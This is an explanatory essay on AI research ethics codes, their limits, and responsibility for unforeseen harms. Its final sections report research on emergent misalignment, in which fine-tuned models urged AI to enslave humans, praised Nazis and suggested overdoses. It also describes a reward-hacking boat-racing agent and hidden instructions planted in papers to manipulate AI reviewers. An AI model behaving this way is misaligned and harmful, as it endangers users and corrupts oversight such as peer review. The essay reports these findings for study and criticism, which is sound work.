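# Ethics codes for AI research and responsibility for AI behaviour nobody foresaw

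## What are ethics codes for AI research, and whom do they bind?

An ethics code for AI research is a written set of duties that a learned society, conference or institution addresses to researchers. Most of the duties are broad. For example, the Association for Computing Machinery's code for all computing professionals (ACM, 2018) has a clause headed "Avoid harm". It covers harm from well-meant work, in which case "those responsible are obliged to undo or mitigate the harm as much as possible". The clause does not exempt people who did not foresee the harm, and it does not specify who "those responsible" are.

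Both points matter for AI because researchers often cannot predict what a trained system will do, or what other people will do with a method once it is public. The organisers of NAACL, a conference on language technology, conceded in 2021 that "no researcher is in a position to perfectly predict future impacts". A code can name only some dangers in advance, and somebody still has to take responsibility for the rest.

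In *Ethics in the Software Development Process*, Gogoll, Zuber and colleagues (2020) draw on the philosopher Michael Davis to identify three purposes of ethics codes. A code guides the individual engineer, gives colleagues a benchmark for calling someone's conduct unethical, and helps a profession, especially a young one, work out what kind of profession it is. They add that codes are partly voluntary commitments and partly obligations with penalties attached. ACM's preamble combines the two, since the code should "inspire and guide" and is also the basis for action against violators. ACM warns that the code is "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems".

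The phrase "AI ethics" is used loosely for several things. Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo distinguished three of them in May 2017, at an open discussion that the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI) held a few months after publishing its own guidelines. Research ethics concerns the conduct of researchers, including their responsibility to society and scientific misconduct, and is not specific to AI. AI ethics concerns the technology, including both the principles for developing and governing AI and its social, legal and economic effects. Ethical AI means machines that themselves act morally. The subject here is research ethics, but the categories overlap. Ema counted JSAI's guidelines mostly as research ethics, yet their last article is about how AI systems should behave.

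### Four kinds of code, and what happens to people who ignore them

A learned society can discipline its own members and hardly anyone else. ACM addresses its code to all computing professionals, including students, but requires only members to commit to it. ACM's enforcement procedure in 2022 likewise covered complaints against members. The lightest penalty was a letter of admonishment, and heavier ones included a ban from conferences, a ban on publishing with ACM, and expulsion. If the accused member contested the finding, the case could go to ACM's Council, which could impose a sanction only if three quarters of all its members voted for it. ACM has since moved appeals from its president to a separate committee.

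Under the 2022 procedure, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation, even if the harm appeared later. If a model did damage three years after its authors violated the code, a complaint could have gone ahead only at the discretion of the ethics committee's chair.

The engineers' society IEEE works in much the same way. According to *Member Conduct Committee*, IEEE's account of the body that oversees discipline, everyone who joins commits to the society's code, and penalties run up to suspension or loss of membership. IEEE (2023) suspended a senior member for five years, but for violating the part of the code on how members treat other people, which covers matters such as discrimination and harassment. Suspending a member for what a research system later did to strangers would be a very different case.

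Conferences have looser ties to researchers than professional societies do, but arguably more influence over them. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues point out in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) that the major conferences shape which research receives attention and legitimacy. Their rules bind anyone who submits a paper or takes part, largely regardless of membership. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) applies its code to authors, reviewers, speakers, organisers, sponsors and attendees. It describes the code as not prescriptive, but in the same document reserves the right to refuse any work that violates it, "at any point". The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which is both a society and a conference organiser, adopts ACM's code in its own *Code of Conduct*, replacing "ACM member" with "ACL member". According to ACL's *Ethics FAQ*,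 reviewers in 2021 who found an ethical problem could recommend accepting the paper on condition that its authors resolved the problem first.

Conference organisers apply sanctions gently when the concern is a paper's effect on the world. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, 2026) calls its ethics review "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and keeps rejection for rare, gross violations. In past cases it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Conferences treat cheating in peer review much more severely. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) may reject every paper by an author whose submission contains hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI reviewer, even if some co-authors knew nothing about them. The organisers also keep the names of people who break the rules and may pass them to other conferences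 on request. For risks to society, ICML's *Research Ethics* requires "a reasonable effort" to identify them and a thoughtful discussion. The difference is understandable, since hidden text in a manuscript is far easier to prove than carelessness about the future, but it means that the heaviest conference sanctions are for misconduct far removed from the harms that worry the public.

Research ethics committees (institutional review boards in the US) are the only one of the four kinds of body that can stop a project before it starts. They have had that power since the 1960s, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), and they can reject a proposal unless the researchers change its design. *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019) notes that researchers who skip the committee can be charged with research misconduct, and that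 journals may refuse or retract the resulting papers.

The last group of codes consists of general statements of principle. Ema's 2017 talk covered the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 statements that the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published that January. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, followed in 2019, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, in 2021. Gogoll and colleagues cite a survey of 84 AI guidelines in which transparency appeared in 73 documents and solidarity in six. The Asilomar, OECD and UNESCO statements have no tribunal that could hear a complaint against an individual researcher. However, the Asilomar and OECD principles reach researchers indirectly through ICLR, which can refuse papers and lists both among the texts that informed its own code.

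| Kind | Who writes the rules | Whom they bind | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of a learned society | The society | Its members | Expulsion |
| Conference rules | The organisers | Authors, reviewers and other participants | Refusal of a paper; for cheating in review, of all an author's papers |
| Research ethics committee | Governments and research institutions | Researchers who work with human subjects | A veto on the project; misconduct charges for skipping review |
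| General statement of principle | International bodies, non-profits, companies | No individual researcher | None |

Several of the codes in force in 2026 are older than the AI systems that researchers now study under them. ACL's 2026 conference still applied ACM's code of 22 June 2018. ICLR planned to review its code every year at first, but the published version lists its last review as August 2020. ICLR still requires all authors who submit to its 2027 conference to read, follow and acknowledge the code. The copy of IEEE's code in IEEE (2020) includes revisions up to June of that year.

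Newer codes tend to be based on these. ICML adapted its guidelines from those of NeurIPS. The European machine-learning conference ECML PKDD drafted its *Ethics* in February 2026, using ICLR's code as a model. ICLR had borrowed from ACM's 2018 code, including, almost word for word, the sentence about undoing unintended harm.

### Why much AI research never reaches an ethics committee

Ethics committees can veto whole projects, but they see little of the harmful AI research because of how they originated. Jordan traces the committees to abuses of people in the name of medicine. The Nuremberg Code followed the crimes of Nazi and Japanese experimenters, and it begins by requiring the subject's voluntary consent. In the United States the decisive scandal was the Tuskegee study, in which researchers followed the course of syphilis in poor Black men for 40 years, with no outside evaluation and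 no safeguards. The Belmont Report then set out three principles for research on people (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), and in 1991 a regulation called the Common Rule turned them into enforceable procedure for federally funded research.

Traditional research ethics rules assume that the researcher does something to a person. A team that trains a model on millions of photographs from the web has no contact with the people in them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that ethics committees traditionally review only research on human subjects, so AI projects that don't directly intervene in someone's body or life often escape review. Many guidelines also exempt publicly available and repurposed data sets, which much AI research uses. Conferences close part of this gap. NeurIPS, for example, applies its privacy and consent rules to both public and private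 data sets.

Timing also limits what committees can do, and a wider remit would not fix that. A committee reviews a proposal before the work begins, but many harms of AI research appear only at later stages. The institute doubts that a single committee could predict these harms, especially the broader effects on society. Committee members are often unpaid volunteers without training in AI.

ACM published an invented case that shows both limits. Quinn, a member of a medical research team, builds a tool that links anonymous genetic test results, anonymous clinical diagnoses, and public social network posts with the names replaced. The ethics board approves the study on the grounds that all the data are anonymous or public and that the users had opted in. Later Quinn finds a bug and suggests publishing the tool's source code so that others can look for more, a step the board never considered.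 In ACM's analysis, publishing the code creates unpredictable risks that someone will re-identify the people in the data, and the board's members may lack the expertise to see that it amounts to releasing the merged records.

### Unintended, unforeseen, unforeseeable

Quinn's case can also help distinguish three words that people often use interchangeably. Suppose the team does publish the code. Another laboratory uses it to prepare training data for a chatbot, and when an employer asks the chatbot about a job applicant, the reply includes his psychiatric diagnosis.

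Nobody aimed at that, so the harm is *unintended*, but it could still have been foreseen. Quinn's colleagues may have discussed leaks of this sort, judged them unlikely and published anyway. Nishi and colleagues credit Do and colleagues (2023) with distinguishing unintended from unanticipated consequences in this way, and with stressing that researchers are responsible for effects they could foresee.

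If the team never thought of the possibility, the harm was also *unforeseen*, but that does not excuse them. ACM treats re-identification as a common risk whenever someone links data sets, so a careful team would have thought of it.

Harm is *unforeseeable* only if a careful person in the same position could not have expected it. The harm in Quinn's case would have been unforeseeable if no known method could recover a name from the merged data when the team published the code, and the chatbot did so with a technique discovered years later.

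The boundary between foreseeable and unforeseeable harm is less firm than these definitions suggest, because it depends on how specifically the harm is described. It was easy to predict that somebody would some day re-identify a patient, but not that a chatbot would give a particular man's diagnosis to a particular employer. Conference rules rely on the distinction without specifying which description counts. NeurIPS tells contributors to consider "foreseeable situations" in which their technology could injure people, and ICML does not expect authors to deal comprehensively with risks from "unforeseeable or speculative" uses of general-purpose methods. Authors are the first to decide which uses are speculative, and they have an obvious interest in defining that category broadly.

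### Responsibility before and after the harm

"Responsible" also has two meanings. *Forward-looking responsibility* is a duty to take care about what has not happened yet. Before publishing the code, Quinn's team should go back to the ethics board, and ACM suggests that the team also consider sharing the code only on request and under restrictions. *Backward-looking responsibility* means answering for what did happen by explaining it, repairing it, accepting blame or paying compensation. Once the chatbot has revealed the man's diagnosis, the questions are who must get the data out of circulation and who owes him something.

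ACM's clause on harm includes duties that apply before harm occurs and duties that apply afterwards. Avoiding harm starts with "careful consideration of potential impacts", and members must undo unintended harm if it happens. Some duties fall between the two. IEEE members agree "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", and a researcher may discover such a danger long after publication but before anyone has come to harm.

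A careless team whose code nobody ever misuses has failed in its forward-looking duty, even though it has no damage to answer for. In the version of the story with the later discovery, a careful team has done everything anyone could ask of it in advance, so blaming it would seem unfair. It may still have to repair the damage, because the duty to repair in ACM's clause does not depend on blame. That duty falls on "those responsible", which here could mean Quinn's team, the laboratory that trained the chatbot, or the company that offered it to employers.

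## Why can no code list every risk in advance?

ACM could add a clause to its code about publishing software that links medical records to social network posts, and the next Quinn would know what to do. It could go on adding clauses, one for each new case. The argument that such a list would never be complete has four steps:

1. A code is a finite text, and its authors write it at a particular time.
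2. Whether an AI system does harm depends on its users, its setting and the other systems around it, as well as on the system itself.
3. People can use general-purpose AI for tasks that nobody chose in advance, and training gives it behaviour that nobody specified.
4. The authors therefore cannot describe every harmful situation, and any list of specific risks will leave some out.

AI differs from most older technology in how it is trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that modern AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written instructions, and that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a small example in which OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it for scoring points. The system learned to spin in circles around the targets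 that gave points and never finished the race. Its developers did not anticipate this, even though they had chosen the reward themselves.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose a model has 20 abilities, such as summarising documents or writing software. People use it in 30 settings, such as hospitals and courts, and they fall into 10 groups, such as doctors, children and fraudsters. That makes 20 × 30 × 10 = 6,000 combinations. Thinking through each one for ten minutes would take one person 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work, which a large learned society could pay for.

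However, some harms come from two uses together. A job applicant's chatbot may write a CV that another company's model then screens, and neither developer has studied the pair. The 6,000 combinations form about 18 million pairs (6,000 × 5,999 ÷ 2), which would take one person about 1,500 years to study at ten minutes each. A twenty-first ability would add 300 combinations and about 1.8 million pairs.

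These numbers are invented, and they overstate the problem in one respect, because most combinations are harmless and a single clause can cover thousands of the others. For example, a ban on revealing health data to employers applies whichever ability and whichever user is involved. The more serious difficulty is that the count assumes the code's writers know all 20 abilities when they write it. They can cover many known dangers in a few clauses, but they can't list a danger that nobody has thought of.

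Published lists of AI risks have large gaps. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 65 published classifications of AI risk and sorted their contents into 24 categories. The most complete document covered 19 categories, and the average was 8. Only 5% of the documents mentioned risks from several AI systems interacting, the source of the 18 million pairs. Some of the gaps are deliberate, since many of the documents had a narrower subject, but the harms that people list also differ from the harms that occur. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) found that developers and researchers both paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of recorded incidents.

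A long list of risks can even do harm if readers assume it is complete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) repeats Koessler and Schuett's warning that risk classifications may give a misleading sense of completeness when no empirical data supports them.

### Hart: rules have unclear edges

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that legislators could settle every case in advance if the world had only a finite number of features and they knew all the ways these could combine. Legislators lack that knowledge "because we are men, not gods".

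Hart gives the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The legislators had cars and buses in mind, but then a child brings an electric toy car. One difficulty is ignorance of fact, because the legislators did not know that such toys would exist. They had also never decided how much quiet they would give up for children's pleasure, because the question had not come up. Hart calls this second difficulty indeterminacy of aim. Every general term has clear cases and doubtful ones, and Hart calls this feature of rules their *open texture*.

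An AI code has the same problem. A clause against surveillance without consent plainly covers a hidden camera that recognises faces. It is much less clear whether the clause covers a tutoring program that infers from a pupil's typing that she is depressed. A tighter definition of "surveillance" could settle the matter now, but Hart warns that this means deciding future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what is at stake in them.

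Hart held that a rule has a core of clear applications. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller, who debated him in 1958, insisted that the wording alone never determines the outcome (Schauer, 2008, *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*). Fuller's counterexample was a working military truck that local people mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. If Fuller was right, researchers need judgement even for risks that a code lists by name. The incompleteness argument depends only on Hart's more modest claim.

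### Collingridge: no good time to write

Whoever writes a code must also choose when to write it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why no moment is ideal. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the other half of the dilemma: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life. That same process makes the technology hard to withdraw.

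The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early, their measures may be ineffective or harmful, but waiting for proof leaves society exposed.

Collingridge thought control was still possible, and he recommended decisions that people can reverse cheaply. He advised keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, and continuing to look for mistakes. Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar technologies can help people avoid big mistakes before they know much about the new one. This limits the incompleteness argument, because people who write codes can often name a type of mistake, such as re-identification, even if they can't predict the specific instance.

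### Boddington: codes presume control

Paula Boddington, an Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on ethics codes for AI, raised a different problem. Davey (2017), in *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence with Paula Boddington*, reports her view that professional codes assume "an adequate level of control" over the product. An engineer whose building collapses cannot plead ignorance, because "you have to be able to work it out mathematically". AI researchers often can't do this. A longer list of risks might not help them, because a duty to prevent a particular behaviour means little to someone with no reliable way to prevent it.

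She acknowledges that her contrast is one of degree. Doctors don't know everything about the medicines they prescribe, and the public accepts some risk. But nine years later, AI is still far from the engineer's end of the scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood and that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how risky a system will be in use.

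Researchers still control whether to release a system, to whom, and what to tell people about it. Quinn's team could not control what another laboratory would do with its software, but it could have chosen not to share the software. Boddington advises being as open as possible about what one knows, what one doesn't know and what the risks are. A code can require this openness even of someone who cannot predict the system's behaviour at all.

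### What a general clause costs

All of this applies to specific clauses. A general clause like "Avoid harm" covers even unforeseen risks, since any damage that an AI system does in 2040 will still be harm, but it gives almost no guidance in a hard case. If Quinn publishes the source code, someone may identify the patients. If Quinn keeps it private, a bug may remain in a medical research tool, which can also hurt patients. Both choices risk harm, and the clause doesn't rank them.

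*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that a shared statement of AI ethics principles can hide unresolved disagreement, because reasonable people differ about what "fairness" or "dignity" requires. Developers then interpret the words as they see fit. Agreement on a principle also does little to justify the particular requirements derived from it, so each step from the principle to a design decision needs its own justification.

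The principles of medical ethics are just as vague, and Mittelstadt gives four reasons why medicine nevertheless copes better:

- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. AI companies owe their main duty to shareholders.
- Doctors can draw on centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, while AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
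- Medicine has tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees, licensing boards and a stock of precedents.
- A negligent doctor can lose the right to practise. A software developer whom ACM or IEEE expels can go back to work the next morning.

One reply from defenders of principles is that principles shape a profession's culture. Medical students don't learn much about treatment from "do no harm", but a profession that keeps repeating it may notice problems it would otherwise have overlooked. A norm that people have absorbed can also guide them where no written rule applies. If this is true, general clauses are most useful for the risks that nobody listed. Whether they work this way is an empirical question, and Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis in which the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour.

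The other reply is that authors can make vague guidelines more specific. For instance, two sensible measures of fairness are sometimes mathematically incompatible, so a guideline can require developers to choose one and tell users which they chose. This does give guidance, but only by adding specific requirements that somebody has to think of in advance.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, argue that general and specific wording differ by degree. Specific rules are clearer and easier to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt to new situations, but enforcing them costs more. Because the risks of the most advanced AI are poorly understood and change quickly, Schuett and colleagues recommend that laws on it start mostly with principles and become more specific over time. In the meantime, they want regulators and outside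 experts to closely monitor how developers apply the principles. A learned society like ACM would find this hard, because it mostly waits for complaints and has nobody to do the monitoring.

Hart offers a way to decide which clauses should be specific. A fixed rule suits an act like killing, because few circumstances change our judgement of it, and legislators can list those few as exceptions. Where circumstances matter a great deal, the law uses a standard such as "reasonable care", and a court decides afterwards what that required. By this test, ICML is right to ban hidden instructions to AI reviewers outright and to ask only for "a reasonable effort" to identify risks to society. The disadvantage, Hart notes, is that people may learn what a standard required only after violating it.

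### Medicine and aviation revise their rules

Other professions manage with incomplete codes, so completeness may be the wrong thing to worry about. According to Mittelstadt, the first code of the American Medical Association (1847) dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of the patient. Respect for the patient's own choices came much later, and the current code covers many treatments and technologies in great detail. Terrible failures often prompted the changes, as with the Nuremberg Code of 1947. Aviation rules also improve after failures. Investigators establish why an aircraft crashed, and regulators can then change the requirements for every aircraft of that type.

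This is a good objection to the view that an incomplete code must fail, since a short list of risks can be enough if the profession corrects it quickly. But revision works only if people notice the harm, trace its cause and can still act on what they learn, and all three are hard in AI. Mittelstadt observes that the effects of a doctor's decision are often immediate and visible, whereas AI developers may never discover what their design choices did to people. When they do discover a problem, they can rarely trace it to one person or decision. And while a regulator can ground a fleet of aircraft, nobody can recall an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

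AI codes have also changed slowly, as the age of ACM's shows, while lists of risks have changed much faster. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) reports that the first edition of the AI Risk Repository contained 777 risks from 43 classifications. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) added about 200 categories at once, and the version that Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) published in March had 1,725 risks from 74 classifications. Much of this growth comes from covering more documents rather than from new dangers, and several entries can describe the same risk. Still, it shows that a small team can update a reference list every few months, and a learned society could refer to such a list in its code without revising the code each time the list changes.

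A code can also require people to look for risks it does not list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades AI companies' safety policies partly on whether they commit to looking for unknown types of risk before release. One policy scored 0% because it described no such procedure.

Even a good revision to an ethics code comes too late for the first victims, and sometimes for many more. The Tuskegee study continued until 1972, 25 years after the Nuremberg Code.

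### Who bears a risk that no clause names?

An incomplete code is still useful, because most cases are ordinary and a list of known dangers can prevent some of them. But something the code doesn't mention isn't necessarily permitted, and someone may still have to answer for it. The code's incompleteness doesn't settle who should bear the loss when an unlisted risk causes harm.

Contracts have the same gap, and economists have studied it for decades. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that nobody can write one because people can't imagine every circumstance, describing them all costs too much, and some are impossible to verify. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to assign each one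 the right reward.

People still trade under contracts that don't cover everything. A farmer's agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but the buyer still doesn't expect to pay for rotten ones. Law and custom supply the missing terms, and the parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose so that a judge with better information can fill it later.

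Ethics codes also need a *default rule* that determines who bears a harm when no specific clause applies. If nobody chooses one, the loss stays with the person harmed. In the story of the chatbot that revealed a man's psychiatric diagnosis, the loss could be assigned in four ways.

Making the victim bear the loss is the cheapest rule to administer, and it protects researchers from ruinous claims over risks they could not have known about. But the victim never agreed to the risk and could do nothing to reduce it.

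**The maker** is usually in the best position to test the system and learn from the failure. Here, though, several organisations contributed to the system, and a university team like Quinn's may have no money to pay.

The employer, as the user, chose to ask a chatbot about an applicant. Users control the setting in which a system is used, but they often understand it less well than anyone else involved.

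Developers and deployers (the organisations that put AI systems to use) could pay into a common fund that compensates victims even when nobody can trace the harm to its source. But the fund gives developers no reason to be careful unless riskier ones pay more.

ACM's code suggests that the maker has a duty to repair unintended harm, but ACM cannot make the laboratory, the chatbot company or the employer pay anything.

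## How well do researchers foresee the effects of their own work?

Holding makers liable for unlisted harms is easier to defend if makers can usually foresee such harms. Much of the evidence on whether AI researchers can do so dates from 2020, when the NeurIPS conference required papers to include an impact statement describing the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. The statements are dated, since NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021 and researchers wrote them two years before ChatGPT. They are still a rare record of almost 1,900 research teams answering the same question at the same time.

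### What the 2020 impact statements mentioned

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) analysed 300 of the statements in random order. One researcher marked passages and grouped them by theme, and all three met periodically to check the groups. They stopped when further statements added little new, then counted how many of the 300 touched on each theme.

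| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Use of the method on other problems | 15% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media, especially misinformation | 6% |
| Wider access to technology | 6% |

Several of these themes are technical merits that authors would have praised anyway. The shares also combine benefits with risks. A team whose method might reduce bias counts the same as one whose method might make it worse, so fewer than 24% of authors warned of biased systems.

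Some statements were very specific; one team worked through what its method could do in parole decisions. Other teams named a field of application without explaining what would happen there, or wrote that the effects would depend on the use. Some authors listed benefits and ended with a caveat, such as that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". This is true of every paper on reinforcement learning, so readers learn nothing from it about the paper in question. About 64% of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though often only as a domain such as healthcare, and 10% mentioned when. Only 24% indicated who should act to prevent harm.

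*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covered all 1,898 papers with simpler measures. Statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for instance by writing "Not applicable", which the conference allowed for very theoretical work. The opt-out rate was 25% in theory and 1% in research on the social aspects of machine learning.

Ashurst and colleagues compared benefits with risks by counting words. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. For "strength" and "limitation", the figures were 1.3 and 0.6. They call this a crude proxy, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word. But Nanayakkara and colleagues found a similar emphasis when they read statements. Some authors discussed only benefits, and a few flatly denied that their work could do any harm. One possible reason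 is that grant applications also ask about broader impact, where the aim is usually to advertise benefits.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper had some authors whose main contribution was this analysis, while most teams had nobody in that role.

Neither study compared the statements with what happened later, so we can tell from the figures what authors paid attention to but not how often they were right. A short statement can also be correct, because some theorems have no foreseeable effect on society.

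### Little time, and little outside help

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority of these 37 spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and 84% wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. Almost half did not find the task challenging, and 43% were confident that they had met the requirement, although nearly 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge that. Others thought the exercise was pointless, including one who likened it to writing fiction.

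The respondents were volunteers who had seen the survey on social media, mailing lists and similar channels, so the percentages are rough. But if they are even close to correct, the statements reflect what researchers could think of in an hour or two among themselves, which is probably much less than they could have foreseen.

For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten North American universities, nine of them working mainly in AI or related areas. All 20 said that researchers should consider unintended consequences throughout a project, and 18 had seen their own work produce some. Yet none of them looked for such consequences proactively. They thought about them when a form required them to, or after something had gone wrong. Ten said they spent too little time on the question, and four said they spent none.

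Many researchers assumed that somebody else was checking for problems. Some relied on their university's ethics board, despite its narrow remit. PhD students expected their supervisors to have spotted any problem already, while several professors believed that students were well prepared because most now take an ethics course. Others trusted their own good intentions, or thought their work too obscure for anyone to misuse.

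One language researcher put a prototype online, expecting the few visitors a research demo normally gets. The public sent it more than a million inputs designed to make it fail. The researcher spent nights fixing the system and answering critics, and eventually published a disclaimer. Another researcher had not anticipated that a computer vision project they worked on would make it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people, but said afterwards that this was "kind of why they were funding us".

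Academia also discourages researchers from looking ahead, because their careers depend on publishing quickly. One participant said "there are no consequences in academia". Twenty interviews can't establish how common these attitudes are. But people who agree to an interview about unintended consequences probably care about them at least as much as their colleagues do, so other researchers may well pay them even less attention.

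### Do aids to imagination help?

The people Do and colleagues interviewed wanted checklists, guidelines and collections of past mistakes. Designers already have many aids. Card decks such as the Envisioning Cards and the Tarot Cards of Tech prompt questions about a product's effects, and designers can also write "design fiction", short stories about a future in which people live with the product. Do and colleagues note that people have often assumed such methods work, and that some are hard to evaluate.

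Two Japanese studies tried to make the search for unforeseen problems more systematic. *An Attempt to Categorize Ethical and Social Issues of AI* (Ishikawa, Mizukami and colleagues, 2020) notes that a product's problems are hard to imagine before it is in use. It compares cases from medicine, social AI, crime prediction and competitive games to find lessons from one field that might apply by analogy to another. This method works only if something similar has happened before.

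In *To what extent can the conceptual framework of applied ethics predict*, Ishikawa, Itoh and colleagues (2022) used two ideas from applied ethics to predict unexplored ethical problems with unprecedented products. They applied a normative theory of discrimination and a thesis about the "fictitiousness of moral actors" to several uses of AI, then discussed how effective the approach was and where it ran into difficulty. A theory of discrimination can suggest questions that an engineer would not have asked, but it is much harder to establish whether the answers are correct, because an unprecedented product has no record to check them against.

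Fujitsu's white paper *AI Ethics Impact* describes how the Japanese technology company applied its own assessment method to real outcomes, using cases from a public database of AI incidents. The method sets out how an AI system and the people around it interact, then examines each interaction for possible problems. But Fujitsu developed it partly from past incidents and presents it as a way to avoid known ones, so success on these cases would be weak evidence that it can foresee new ones.

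A convincing test would have some people predict harms with the aid and others without it, then compare both sets of predictions with what happened. It would also have to count false alarms, because otherwise an aid that listed the same 500 harms for every project would score well.

Sometimes a single question is enough to make researchers see a risk they had overlooked. Fabio Urbina and colleagues used AI to look for new medicines. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), they admitted that they had never considered that anyone could misuse their tool to cause harm until the organisers of a security conference invited them to speak about misuse. Once they looked into it, they soon concluded that the danger was real. The risk was foreseeable, since people have known for more than a century that chemistry can produce weapons as well as medicines.

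### Emergent misalignment: a result that surprised the experts

Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit in California, came across a much less predictable effect in work they published in February 2025. They were studying *fine-tuning*, in which developers train a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. In each of their 6,000 examples, a user asks for code and receives code with a security flaw, without any warning. They fine-tuned several models on these examples, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

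The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. These answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazis, and a suggestion that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave such answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. Betley and colleagues called the effect *emergent misalignment*, where "misaligned" means at odds with human values.

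Betley called the result "a totally accidental finding". The team had asked the model to rate its own alignment, and it gave itself 40 out of 100. To see whether something was really wrong, they asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. The malicious answers appeared only when they then asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* describes the experiments that narrowed down the cause. Models behaved normally when trained on secure code for the same requests, or on insecure code that the users in the examples had requested for educational purposes. So insecure code alone was not enough to corrupt the model, and the apparent intention behind it seemed to matter. The amount of data also mattered, since 500 examples had little effect.

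Betley and colleagues surveyed AI safety researchers before publication because people tend to say, after a discovery like this, that they could have predicted it. The researchers rated how surprising they would find various possible results. They rated the real ones as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler and the hostility to humans. These ratings are weaker evidence than failed predictions would be, but they come from the people best placed to foresee the effect.

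The effect was easy to reproduce. Quanta Magazine reports that within months, researchers at Imperial College London got misaligned answers 40% of the time from models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model proposed robbing a bank. OpenAI traced the effect largely to an internal pattern that is most active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. It also found that 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring misalignment back to 0% in the model trained on insecure code.

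Researchers also found in 2025 that training on harmless data can cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, tested this again by fine-tuning models on unusual aesthetic preferences and on toilet humour. Of the coherent answers, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on the toilet humour, close to the 4.0% that another team had measured after training on insecure code. Rates vary a lot between experiments. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) measured 27% to 35% for models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data.

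Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn against reading too much into any of these percentages, which depend on the questions, the AI model that judges the answers and the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned. Some "misaligned" answers may also come from a model that has simply become less competent. In tests of eight models and 13 data sets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. By late 2026 researchers could produce emergent misalignment at will, but Domingues and colleagues describe its cause as contested. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous persona, others point to the intentions that the data imply, and others to the training process itself.

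### Can anyone predict what training will do?

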